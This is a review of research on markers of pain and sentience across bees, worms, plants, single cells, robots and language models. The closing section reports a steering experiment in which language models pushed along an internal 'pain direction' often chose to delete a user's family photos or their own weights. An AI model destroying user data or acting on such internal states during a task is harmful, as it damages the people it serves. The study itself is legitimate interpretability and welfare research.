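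However, Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda reanalysed the data and found no support for the original conclusion, according to a summary on the website Bee-ing Human. The statistical dispute is mainly about whether heat and sweetness interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. Without an interaction, a simple creature could produce the same choices by subtracting a fixed penalty for heat from a fixed attraction to sugar.

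Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* (2026), replied that their critics had tested the wrong statistical model. Their own model allows individual bees to differ in how they respond to heat, and it fits the data much better. It gives a p-value of 0.033 for the interaction, which stays below the usual threshold of 0.05 if they include the nine bees they had excluded (0.037) or leave out one bee their critics singled out (0.041). Read and Nityananda, in *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception* (2026), were not persuaded. All three p-values are close enough to the threshold that a larger experiment would be more useful than further analysis of the same bees.

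The follow-up is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gibbons and colleagues found no significant difference between the bees' choices from memory and their choices in the original experiment. But they tested only about ten bees, and one comparison had a p-value of 0.07, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

Even a clear interaction would not by itself distinguish the bees from the worms. Diacetyl inhibits RIM, which should weaken the tyramine signal and so reduce the worm's response to fructose. The effect of the fructose barrier would then depend on the odour, which is an interaction. The better reason to give the bees more weight is that they chose between colours that meant nothing to them before the experiment.

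### Seven ways to make a trade-off

Even a trade-off based on memory could occur without feeling. Brown and Birch list seven mechanisms that could produce trade-offs, and three of them don't involve sentience.

| Mechanism | How it produces the trade-off | Involves sentience? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers good and bad experiences alongside other information and makes an explicit decision. | Yes |
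| Automatic affective competition | The animal feels, imagines or remembers several good and bad experiences at once, and their relative strength determines what it does. | Yes |
| Attention capture | Signals compete before the animal is conscious of them. It feels only the winner, which drives its action. | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Earlier feelings have shaped a habit. The animal need not feel anything when it chooses. | Yes, during learning |
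| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress each other, as hunger suppresses the worm's response to fructose. | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has shaped a habit. | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Natural selection has built in a rule, as in the parasitoid wasps. | No |

The second mechanism resembles the one that first led researchers to study trade-offs. In experiments by Michel Cabanac and colleagues, thirsty rats went through a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink. The amount they drank rose smoothly with the warmth of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. Cabanac thought the rats weighed cold against sweetness in a common currency of pleasure and displeasure, and kept drinking as long as the experience felt good on balance.

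One objection is that pain often makes people worse at weighing their options. It distracts them from simple tasks, such as telling a high tone from a low one, and makes them focus on ending their current pain. Brown and Birch included attention capture partly because of this. If pain works this way, an animal in severe pain might make poor trade-offs, and failing the test would be only weak evidence that it feels nothing.

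The table also shows a limit of the bee experiment. The bees chose feeders by learned colours, which is evidence against a fixed rule and against direct competition between sensations. But they could have learned the colours through how the heat and sugar felt or through reward signals they never felt, and they might choose the same feeders in both cases. People also seem able to learn some things from events they don't notice, though the evidence is mixed.

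Brown and Birch suggest looking for differences in how an animal makes trade-offs. A bee might require more sugar to put up with heat it feels now than with heat it only remembers, if current pain holds attention more strongly. They don't treat this as a firm prediction, since people sometimes choose a greater pain now over dreading a smaller one later. Finding such a difference would help show which mechanisms are at work, but an unfelt signal could presumably also be stronger while the heat is present.

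### Andrews's count of the worm's criteria

Trade-offs are only one of the eight criteria. In their 2021 report, Birch and colleagues doubted that nematodes make real trade-offs, because one reflex seems merely to inhibit another. In 2024 the philosopher Kristin Andrews, who thinks scientists should start by presuming that all animals are conscious, pointed out that the worms do well even if they fail this one. She counts four others that they meet:

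- They have nociceptors, and biologists use them as a standard animal for studying how nociceptors work.
- Different parts of the nerve ring, which serves as the worm's brain, route information from the senses to a place where the worm combines it.
- Morphine changes how long they take to respond to heat, and the effect depends on the dose.
- They can learn associations involving taste, smell, temperature and oxygen.

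Under the report's grading system, three criteria met with high confidence amount to "substantial evidence" of sentience. Andrews concludes that anyone who accepts the system should take nematode sentience seriously. Elizabeth Irvine assumes that the worms are not conscious and concludes instead that nociceptors, trade-offs and associative learning are poor markers of sentience.

The four criteria are not very strong evidence of pain in the worm. Nociceptors alone count for little, and even a severed spinal cord responds to morphine and learns simple associations. Schnell and colleagues' stricter learning criterion would also exclude the simplest of the worm's associations. But these objections apply equally to crabs and insects wherever their scores depend on similar evidence, so accepting that evidence for a crab while dismissing it for a worm requires a relevant difference between them.

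Andrews also objects that the grading system gives researchers no way to discover that a marker is invalid. She imagines finding that the larvae of sea sponges, which have no brain, trade off darkness against a good surface to settle on. Under the system, this would neither show that sponges are sentient nor count against trade-offs as a marker. Brown and Birch do allow for revision, as in their stricter account of trade-offs. But researchers might tighten a criterion whenever an animal they think is not sentient meets it, and then the list would only reflect what they already believed.

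One safeguard would be to set the stricter test in advance and give it to the worms as well. Some evidence suggests that worms can learn their way through a simple maze to food and still find the way once the food cues are gone. Researchers could train worms to expect food beyond a fructose barrier in one arm of a maze, remove the food and the fructose, and see whether hungry worms chose that arm more often than well-fed ones. If they did, and the effect depended on how strong the barrier had been, it would be hard to count the bees' choices as evidence of feeling without also counting the worms'.

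## Learning and avoidance in single cells and plants

Biologists have reported that plants and single-celled organisms, which have no neurons, avoid harm, get used to harmless disturbances and learn what predicts a shock. In *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, Money (2026) recalls that the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings thought that if an amoeba were large enough to be part of everyday life, people would credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger on the same grounds as they do a dog.

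Most researchers assume that single cells and plants feel nothing, so these organisms should provide the clearest false positives. But researchers dispute whether the organisms in several of the best-known experiments actually passed the tests.

### Telling habituation from fatigue

Habituation is a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. It is probably the simplest kind of learning, and *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) explains it by the drawbacks of defensive responses. For example, the sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaves when touched, and folded leaves catch less light. If it stayed folded whenever raindrops hit it, it would lose a lot of energy for no benefit.

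A response can also decline because the organism is exhausted or its sensors have stopped registering the stimulus. To rule out exhaustion, experimenters present a new stimulus, which should produce a response only if the organism is not exhausted. They may then present the original stimulus again. In animals, the new stimulus often temporarily restores the response to the original one, an effect called dishabituation.

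Experimenters also check that the response recovers after a rest. *Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis* describes roots that turn towards the negative electrode in an electric field, then stop responding. After ten hours in the field, a 15-minute pause did not restore the response, half an hour restored part of it and an hour restored all of it. Recovery is weaker evidence of habituation than a response to a new stimulus, because a tired organism would also recover after a rest.

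### The Mimosa experiment

Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, tested habituation by dropping potted Mimosa plants 15 centimetres onto foam. Each of 56 plants received seven series of 60 drops in one day. At first the leaves folded, but they began to reopen after four to six drops, and by the end of the day they had stopped folding. Plants kept in dim light, which would be harmed most by losing any of that light, habituated faster.

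The team then shook the plants for five seconds, and the leaves folded again. Ten minutes later, the plants still did not respond to the drops. The folding shows that the leaves could still move, but it isn't dishabituation in the usual sense, because the response to the drops did not return. Biegler objected in 2017 that fatigue might explain some of the data. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied in *Plants learn and remember* (2017) that exhausted plants could not have folded completely when shaken. That seems right for complete exhaustion, but a partly tired plant might still respond to a stronger stimulus, so it would help to train some plants with shaking and test them with drops.

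The claim that attracted most attention, that the plants remembered their training for 28 days, is less well supported than habituation itself. Gagliano and colleagues measured the leaves only at the end of each series of 60 drops, by which time even an inexperienced plant has begun to habituate. After 28 days, the leaves of plants trained in dim light were about as open as at the end of training, but also about as open as after their first 60 drops.

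Plants trained in bright light kept their leaves more open after 28 days than before, but the researchers had since moved them to dim light, which also has that effect. Comparing them with untrained plants dropped 60 times in the same light would have helped separate the effect of training from that of light, but the control plants were dropped only once.

Habituation in Mimosa is well replicated. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli* (2021), a field study in Costa Rica, found it in wild plants. Plants that had received the same light touches 15 days earlier habituated faster, which is better evidence of lasting memory, though over a shorter period.

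The wild plants did not habituate to simulated leaf damage, so Mimosa seems to meet at least part of Sneddon and colleagues' requirement that harmful events have different effects from harmless ones. It also makes something like a trade-off, since Gagliano and colleagues cite earlier work in which the plants more readily risked exposing their leaves in dim light. A fixed rule linking light to leaf movement could produce this behavior, so it would not satisfy Brown and Birch's stricter account of trade-offs.

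### Peas and the breeze

Learning that one event predicts another is closer to the seventh criterion of Birch and colleagues. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) tested for this in pea seedlings growing in the dark inside Y-shaped tubes. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew into one arm of the tube, and an hour later a blue light came on for an hour. The fan and light were in the same arm for some seedlings and in opposite arms for others. The light switched sides unpredictably, so only the fan indicated where it would appear.

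The seedlings reached the fork on the fourth day. The team left 19 of them undisturbed, and all 19 grew towards the arm where the light had last shone. The other 26 received only the fan, placed so that it predicted light in the other arm. Of these, 62% of the seedlings trained with the fan and light in the same arm grew towards the fan, and 69% of those trained with them in different arms grew away from it.

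These percentages are 8 of 13 seedlings and 9 of 13. If the 26 seedlings had chosen at random, at least 17 would have grown in the direction predicted by their training about 8% of the time. The statistical case for learning therefore depends on the contrast with the undisturbed seedlings, which all followed the light. But if the breeze had merely disrupted growth towards light, the seedlings would have split roughly evenly, and the result could have looked much the same. In a second experiment, most seedlings also grew towards the fan, but only when they were trained during their daytime.

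Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the main experiment with 203 usable seedlings and a scorer who did not know how each had been trained. The fan made no significant difference to the direction in which the seedlings grew. However, the undisturbed seedlings showed only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that this made the test meaningless. Pavlov could not have taught a dog to salivate at a signal for food if food had not already made it salivate. They suspected stray light, since Markel's tubes stood close together in a small cabinet, while their own had stood about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room.

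In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) conceded that the closer spacing let in more background light, but argued that each seedling received far more light from its own lamp. The lamps also came on at the same time, so no stray light reached the seedlings during the dark periods. Markel was more surprised that all the undisturbed control peas in Gagliano's original experiment followed a single hour of light, despite earlier sessions with light from the other side. Experiments on growth towards light usually shine it from one side for 3 to 24 hours, and seedlings of another species, *Arabidopsis*, have barely begun to bend after one hour.

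The claim that peas can learn by association remains unreplicated and contested. Markel's attempted replication did not reproduce the response to light that the test depends on, so it did not refute the claim. Earlier work adds little support. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of experiments on associative learning in plants, most of them from the 1960s, that found some positive results but no replications of them.

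### Avoidance and habituation in single cells

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives attached to a surface. Jennings reported in 1906 that if he kept irritating it, the cell would bend away, change the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs it uses to move water), contract and finally detach. The sequence looks rather like the behavior of an animal trying one remedy after another.

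*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) explains that other researchers largely discredited this avoidance sequence after failing to reproduce it, but they had used a different species of *Stentor*. In 2019 a team that included one of the review's authors replicated the sequence in the original species. It is less clear whether the behaviour counts as learning, since a cell could produce it by roughly tracking how much it has recently been irritated.

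Another species, *Stentor coeruleus*, contracts when an experimenter taps it but gradually stops responding to repeated taps (habituation). The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) describes research showing that it does this with molecular machinery like that of neurons. The resemblance is only partial. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein production speed up habituation in *Stentor*, contrary to their effects in animals.

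The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several square metres. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine, both harmless but repellent, to reach food. The slime moulds hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed about as fast as those on a plain bridge. In control tests, those that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and the aversion returned after two days without the repellent.

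A later study from Dussutour's laboratory suggested a very simple mechanism for habituation. Slime moulds that got used to salt had absorbed it, and making others absorb salt for two hours had the same effect as training. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) models the process in *Physarum*, and *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation. Habituation in single cells is therefore well established, but it seems to require very little. Birch and colleagues' eight criteria don't include it, and these results are a good reason to leave it out.

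### Conditioning in Paramecium

In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber tried to train *Paramecium*, which eats bacteria. She repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria into the culture for 15 seconds at a time. Afterwards, more paramecia clung to a clean wire than before, which did not happen when she used only a clean wire throughout. The effect lasted at least three hours when she spaced out the training sessions, but not when she crowded them together. Spaced training also improves memory in bees and people.

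Gelber's critic Donald Jensen suspected that bacteria had come off the wire and stayed nearby, so the paramecia were simply gathering where there was food. Gelber answered that she stirred the water between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Two other researchers then reproduced her main finding, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the water vigorously after training.

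Gershman and colleagues think this result is compatible with learning, because stirring spreads the food around and the wire no longer predicts where the food is. Animals also stop responding to a signal that no longer predicts anything. This explanation seems a bit strained, because it requires one stir to undo the training, while leftover bacteria would explain the result directly. But nobody had checked how vigorous stirring affects paramecia. Gershman and colleagues quote the psychologist James McConnell's remark that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze if someone had just shaken it.

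Other researchers have reproduced the behaviour Gelber reported, but whether it is learning is contested. Gershman and colleagues find Gelber's evidence convincing. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* (2021) is more sceptical and says that many studies of learning in these organisms lack proper controls.

A 1979 experiment by Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid is more relevant to pain because it used shocks instead of food. Paramecia jerk backwards when shocked. After the team repeatedly paired a vibration with a shock, the paramecia jerked at the vibration alone. Gershman and colleagues report that the learning lasted up to 24 hours.

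The shocks might have made the paramecia more likely to jerk at anything, which psychologists call pseudo-conditioning. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (2008) says that the experiment did not rule this out. But according to Gershman and colleagues, the experimenters also gave some paramecia vibrations and shocks at unrelated times, and these cells did not learn. If pseudo-conditioning were the explanation, they should have jerked at the vibration too. This control makes the experiment the best evidence that a single cell can learn to anticipate harm. The result still needs independent replication, since other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, and some may have reflected chemical changes in the water.

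At least one claim of learning in single cells has held up less well. Paramecia in a narrow tube got faster at escaping by swimming downwards, and some researchers took this as learning from the relief of getting out. When other researchers tested *Stentor* in 1994, the cells swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top.

Researchers continue to report learning in single cells. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, reported conditioning in amoebae. The news site Refractor describes a 2026 study in which Gershman and others found associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*. Gershman said the result surprised him because there was no earlier evidence of such learning in that organism.

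Gershman and colleagues are mainly interested in where memories are stored. A single cell has no connections between neurons to strengthen, so if it learns, it must store the memory inside itself. Neurons might also store memories this way. The paper cites evidence that individual cells in the cerebellum record the interval between a signal and the event it predicts, during blink conditioning of the kind decerebrate animals can learn. If so, an animal could learn even the timing of a harm without using much of its brain.

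### What anaesthetics do to plants

The French physiologist Claude Bernard reported in 1878 that anaesthetics affect plants as well as animals. Researchers have since found that anaesthetics stop leaf movements, delay germination and block the electrical signals that close a Venus flytrap. Mason and Lavery also cite an experiment in which Mimosa leaves responded less to a lit match when sprayed with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic.

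This looks like the evidence that Birch and colleagues count towards their fourth criterion, such as the finding that glass prawns groomed an injured antenna less after a local anaesthetic.

Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, explain that general anaesthetics disrupt processes that occur in nearly all living things. They alter the channels through which ions cross cell membranes, and they can break down microtubules, which help give a cell its structure. A Mimosa leaf needs electrical signals to fold, so if a drug blocks those signals, the leaf will stay open whether or not the plant felt pain.

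The same objection applies to the prawns to some extent, since a local anaesthetic could stop the signal from the antenna before it causes any feeling. It applies much less to the injured octopuses that preferred a chamber where they had received pain relief. The drug led them to do something new, and a blocked signal can't explain why they preferred the place where it was blocked. Mason and Lavery raise a separate objection, that simple learning might explain the preference.

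The plant biologist František Baluška has argued that stressed plants may relieve their own pain, because they produce anaesthetic substances such as ethylene. Draguhn and colleagues reply that ethylene is a hormone that regulates growth and ageing throughout a plant's life, as well as responses to drought, cold and wounds. Baluška also points out that plants have receptors for glutamate and GABA, which carry signals between neurons in animals. But plants use glutamate for many other purposes, such as germination, and their GABA receptor is unrelated to the animal one.

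### The dispute over plant sentience

The idea that plants feel is much older than these experiments. *G. T. Fechner (1848): Plants as sentient living beings* (2026) reports that the German scientist Gustav Fechner noticed habituation in plants, and treats the modern Mimosa results as support for the view that plants, which have no nerves, can do what animals do with nerves.

Current defenders of plant sentience differ in how much they claim. Baluška and the late psychologist Arthur Reber hold that even single cells are sentient. The philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Paco Calvo make a more cautious case in *Plant sentience? Between romanticism and denial*. They argue that plant sentience deserves serious investigation, and that researchers have excluded plants partly because they wrongly assume that plant behaviour is inflexible.

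The plant biologist Lincoln Taiz rejected the conclusions of the Mimosa study early on, according to Discover's *A String of Unusual Experiments Claim to Show Plants Can Think*. He also co-wrote *Debunking a myth* with Mallatt, Draguhn and others. Draguhn and colleagues emphasise that plants have no nociceptive cells and no brain-like structure that could combine signals about damage. A wounded plant sends electrical and chemical signals to its other parts, but as far as they know the electrical signals travel only one way, without the feedback found in nervous systems. No one has shown operant learning in plants, or learned avoidance of a place where harm occurred.

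*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) suggests that the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to describe it. This fairly describes the dispute over wound signals, which nobody doubts exist, but not the dispute over the pea experiment, which is about whether the plants learned anything.

Birch makes a different objection in a commentary on Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's article. Animals develop flexibly, but biologists don't take this as evidence of sentience, since sentience is a product of an animal's development and doesn't guide it. He thinks the same standard should apply to plants, even though they adjust their development in such remarkable ways that it is tempting to say they decide or choose. The evidence is much stronger for octopuses, in which researchers have clearly demonstrated pain markers originally developed for mammals and identified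 parts of the nervous system that could plausibly support feeling.

Three of the eight criteria require nociceptors or brain regions, so a plant could never meet them. The behavioural criteria don't mention a nervous system, but plants don't clearly meet those either. No experiment described here shows a plant guarding a wound or seeking out an anaesthetic when injured.

### Discrediting a marker or widening the circle

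Suppose someone showed beyond doubt that a plant had passed a test of pain. Mason and Lavery would conclude that passing the test doesn't require feeling, while Baluška could conclude that the plant feels. Which conclusion is more reasonable depends on how confident one was beforehand in the test and in the plant's lack of feeling.

In an invented example, someone is 70% sure that a certain behaviour requires feeling and thinks there is a 2% chance that plants feel. If these are independent, the probability that the behaviour requires feeling and plants have none is about 69% (0.70 × 0.98). If a plant will show the behaviour in every other case, then seeing a plant show it rules this case out, and the remaining 31% is scaled up to 100%. The chance that plants feel rises from 2% to about 6%, but the chance that the behaviour requires feeling falls from 70% to about 4%.

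The result raises this person's estimate of the chance that plants feel, but mostly it lowers their confidence that the behaviour requires feeling. Someone else could reason just as correctly from the same experiment but start with a 40% chance that plants feel. That person would end up at 69%, and would still think it about 48% likely that the behaviour requires feeling.

This calculation applies only if the plant meets the criterion. Habituation and the effects of anaesthetics are well enough established in plants and single cells to show that neither is good evidence of feeling by itself. Associative learning is less well established, because the pea result has not been replicated and the *Paramecium* results are contested. Mason and Lavery note the failed replication but still count associative learning among the things plants and protozoa may do. Spinal cords and decerebrate mammals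 provide a stronger case against using associative learning as a marker of feeling, because their learning is better established, although some researchers doubt that decerebrate animals feel nothing.

Draguhn and colleagues concede that Baluška's idea that plants relieve their own pain may deserve an experiment. One possible experiment would let roots grow between soil with an anaesthetic and soil without it, to see whether only injured roots favour the anaesthetic. It would need careful controls, because a substance that affects growth could bend an injured root towards it without relieving any pain.

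## Robots and software that pass pain tests

Engineers can redesign a robot until it meets a criterion for pain, which nobody can do with a plant. If a criterion requires guarding a wound or trading off harm against reward, they can usually build a machine that behaves that way. Almost everyone assumes that the machines built so far feel nothing, so false positives are easy to produce. The implications for animals are less clear, because natural selection did not shape animals to meet these criteria.

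### Robots that react to damage

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, describe a controller that helps a robot arm protect itself in collisions. Their software simulates a skin two centimetres thick, with three layers of artificial neurons. The deeper an object presses into the skin, the more neurons fire. The software combines signals for the depth, speed and pressure of the contact with a measure of how often it recurs, then assigns the contact to one of four classes:

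- **No pain:** the arm compensates for the push and carries on with its task.
- **Light pain:** it draws back smoothly and returns when the contact ends.
- **Moderate pain:** it draws back faster and further, and takes longer to return.
- **Severe pain:** it abandons the task, goes passive and stays that way until a person intervenes.

The controller was tested on a physical robot arm with a sensor at its tip. The arm withdrew further when a person pressed harder, and repeated presses made it stiffer. When the sensor touched a cup of very hot water, the arm moved every joint by 5 degrees and waited four seconds before going back.

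Kuehn and Haddadin modelled only nociceptive signals and left out the emotional side of pain, despite their paper's title. In a 2021 interview with the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Haddadin called robots tools and described artificial pain as a technical signal based on sensor data. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* recommends watching the video of the arm while imagining it saying "Ouch!" louder each time, which is easy to do.

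Engineers have since built some of these functions into hardware. *Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics* (2024) reviews electronic nociceptors that respond only above a threshold and become more sensitive after a strong stimulus. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) describes a skin-covered arm whose withdrawal depends on how sharply the pressure changes. The paper calls this artificial nociception, as distinct from subjective pain. It also mentions the play *R.U.R.*, in which robots keep damaging themselves because they feel almost no pain, and a scientist's remedy is to make them feel it. Engineers seem to have given robots this kind of protection without making them feel pain.

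These robots do little to undermine the eight criteria of Birch, Burn and colleagues. A graded withdrawal is still a reflex, and an electronic nociceptor would meet at most the first criterion, which is weak evidence on its own.

### Adamo's argument about insects

The biologist Shelley Adamo uses more sophisticated machines to argue that insects probably don't feel pain, first in *Do insects feel pain?* (2016) and later in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019). The usual explanation of why pain evolved is that it lets an animal respond flexibly to harm instead of by reflex. Adamo replies that robots and software can have this flexibility without pain. Her examples suggest that a designer can add the signs of pain one at a time:

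- **Trade-offs:** a robot that has to feed and survive normally accepts low-quality food, but takes only high-quality food when it detects an artificial predator.
- **Avoidance learning:** a robotic rat has a "discomfort" signal that switches on when it is wet, and it learns to solve a water maze, in which a rat has to find a platform to get out of the water.
- **Guarding:** computer-controlled characters in the video game *Fallout 4* limp and guard their wounds.

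The game characters are the weakest example because they have no tissue to protect, so their guarding is only an animation. By contrast, a brown crab that covers its wound when it meets another crab may avoid further injury.

The robotic rat is a better example. Its "discomfort" is just the designers' name for a signal that the program works to reduce. They supplied this signal and a way of learning from it, but the robot had to learn the route to the platform. Decerebrate rats failed this kind of task, which Mason and Lavery counted in favour of operant learning as a marker. If the robot feels nothing, learning to escape from water doesn't require feeling.

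Adamo then argues that natural selection should favour a circuit that produces the same behaviour without pain, if that circuit uses less energy. A fruit fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons, so even 100 extra neurons for feeling pain would increase its energy use by 0.1%.

This argument assumes that pain needs extra neurons beyond those that control the behaviour. If feeling is simply what certain decision-making circuits do, it needs no extra neurons. The argument also seems to count against pain in mammals, since they would have no reason to evolve it either if unfeeling circuits brought all the same benefits. Adamo could answer that an extra neuron is proportionately about a million times more of a burden for a fly than for a human. But even the smaller burden on a human would need some benefit to justify it.

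She also argues that insect brains seem to lack a network like the one that combines information about harm with memory and emotion when people feel pain. But she concedes that insects might have a more modest experience that depends on a simpler network.

### An agent designed to have feelings

Mark Solms, the neuropsychologist who places the source of feeling in the upper brainstem, is trying to build a machine that feels. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly et al., 2026) describes a simulated agent that must meet three needs to stay "alive" in a simple virtual world.

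The agent tracks each need separately, rather than adding them together, and decides which to prioritise given the opportunities around it. In the team's example, an animal in a burning building might be at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it tracked only the total, 16 out of 20, it could lower that number by avoiding the flames, and then suffocate.

The agent also has no direct access to its simulated body or surroundings. It infers its probable state from limited signals, and its confidence in its plans rises or falls with the results. Solms and colleagues think these changes in confidence about survival are the physical basis of feeling.

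One proposed test for feeling is the hedonic place preference test, which won an informal poll of consciousness researchers at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu. An animal receives a drug such as cocaine in one place, and the experimenter checks whether it later prefers that place. Zebrafish do, and because the drug meets no bodily need, the natural explanation is that the fish liked how it felt. Similar reasoning is behind the eighth criterion of Birch, Burn and colleagues, as when an injured octopus prefers a chamber where it had pain relief.

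Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass the test, but they don't report running it. In an invented example, a green light has come with energy nine times out of ten. The experimenters then put a green light where there is no energy. The agent infers that it is probably about to meet its need, so it goes to the light and keeps returning. Eventually the unmet need grows enough to outweigh the misleading signal.

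Solms and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only hijacks a reward signal that the programmers put there. They reply that human addiction also hijacks a reward signal, and that human feelings must have some physical mechanism too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that programmed behaviour can't involve feeling, but it doesn't answer the more modest objection that the hijacked signal would produce the same behaviour whether or not the agent felt anything.

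The team largely accepts that point. They imagine a "zombie", a system with no experience, whose faulty sensor registers cocaine as food. It would also pass the test, although it would soon run out of fuel. They conclude that one can infer nothing concrete about experience from passing alone, and that the crucial test is "one of mechanism, not of behaviour".

Their case therefore depends on whether this mechanism is enough for feeling. They argue that the agent's states are good or bad from its own point of view, differ in kind from one need to another, and compete for priority, and that feeling consists of nothing more. But a robot vacuum cleaner that estimates its battery charge from imperfect signals and returns to its dock when the estimate is low already has a simple version of the first feature. Giving it two more needs and a way to choose among them would make it more like the agent,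 but it's hard to see why that would give it experience.

Someone who accepts the theory will think the agent feels, so they wouldn't count its place preference as a false positive. For everyone else, an agent that behaved as predicted would weaken place preference as a marker, but less than a plant or a spinal cord would, because the experimenters chose the misleading signal knowing what the agent would infer from it.

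### Telling language models about pain

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. They can describe pain fluently, but they could have learned this from people's descriptions, so researchers have looked for tests that don't depend on asking a model how it feels.

In an early study, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the motivational trade-off test for language models. They told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to get as many points as possible. Choosing 3 earned the most points, and without the threat of pain, every model chose it in all 50 runs. In other runs, the instructions said that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, at a level that varied from prompt to prompt.

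When the pain was on a numerical scale, three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+) mostly chose 3 at low levels of pain and switched away from it at higher ones. Two Google models avoided the pain however mild it was, perhaps because their safety training discouraged anything that sounded harmful. In one odd result, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

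The pain was only a word in the prompt, so no model received anything that could hurt it. A person playing the game on behalf of a fictional character might choose the same way. Keeling and colleagues concluded that some models represent how strongly pain motivates people, but left open whether pain motivates the models themselves. They did not think the results made the models sentience candidates, Birch's term for beings with a realistic possibility of sentience, but they thought the question deserved more research.

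In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let Anthropic's models explore four virtual rooms containing messages about their favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. The models generally chose rooms that matched what they had said they liked, though some did so more consistently than others. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if independent measures agree, they are probably measuring the same thing. However, these two measures may not be very independent, because a model could learn from the same texts both to say that it likes philosophy and to choose a room full of it.

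### A direction for pain inside language models

A later study looked inside the models. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, searched for a pattern of internal activity specific to pain. They wrote 200 sentences, half describing physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half described related things such as fear, anger, bad events and painless bodily sensations. When a model processes a sentence, its internal activity at any layer is a long list of numbers, so the team could calculate

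pain direction = average activity for pain sentences − average activity for the other sentences.

They then removed the main patterns that the other sentences shared. They did this for 25 models with publicly available parameters, from five families and of very different sizes. In every model, a randomly chosen pain sentence had at least a 93% chance of scoring higher on the direction than a randomly chosen control sentence. Sentences about painless injuries scored in between, so the direction mostly tracks pain but also, to some extent, injury.

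To test the direction's effect, the team "steered" models by adding it to their activity while they were writing. After neutral prompts, such as one about putting an object in a drawer, steered models wrote that they felt trapped, worthless or unloved, but they hardly ever mentioned bodies.

The main behavioural test was based on experiments in which animals give themselves painkillers. Tagliabue and colleagues used three versions of one model, Qwen 2.5, and first trained them to stop automatically denying that they could feel pain. Each model then chose between two buttons. For example, one button would relieve its pain but delete the user's family photos, and the other would do nothing. The buttons had no real consequences for users, but the relief button did turn off the steering in some steered models.

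When relief was available, the two larger models chose the harmful button in 25% to 71% of first choices with steering, and in no more than 4% without it. So far, the models look rather like animals that will give up a lot to get a painkiller.

But the promise of relief did not matter. The table shows what the middle-sized model did when it was promised nothing for pressing the harmful button. The comparison directions include random ones and ones the team extracted for fear and sadness.

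| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

*Percentage of first choices that went to the first option. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training.*

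Across all the tests of this kind, including some on the largest model, steered models chose to delete photos or weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. Several other results also count against relief-seeking:

- Adding a promise of relief to the photo-deleting button made the model *less* likely to choose it (55% instead of 75%).
- When relief was free and the other button did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time. The unsteered model did so 86% of the time.
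- Models were much less likely to press the button again if it had really turned off the steering. This looks like satisfaction with a painkiller, but the difference was almost as large when the team steered with a random direction.
- When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model often named the harmful one both times.

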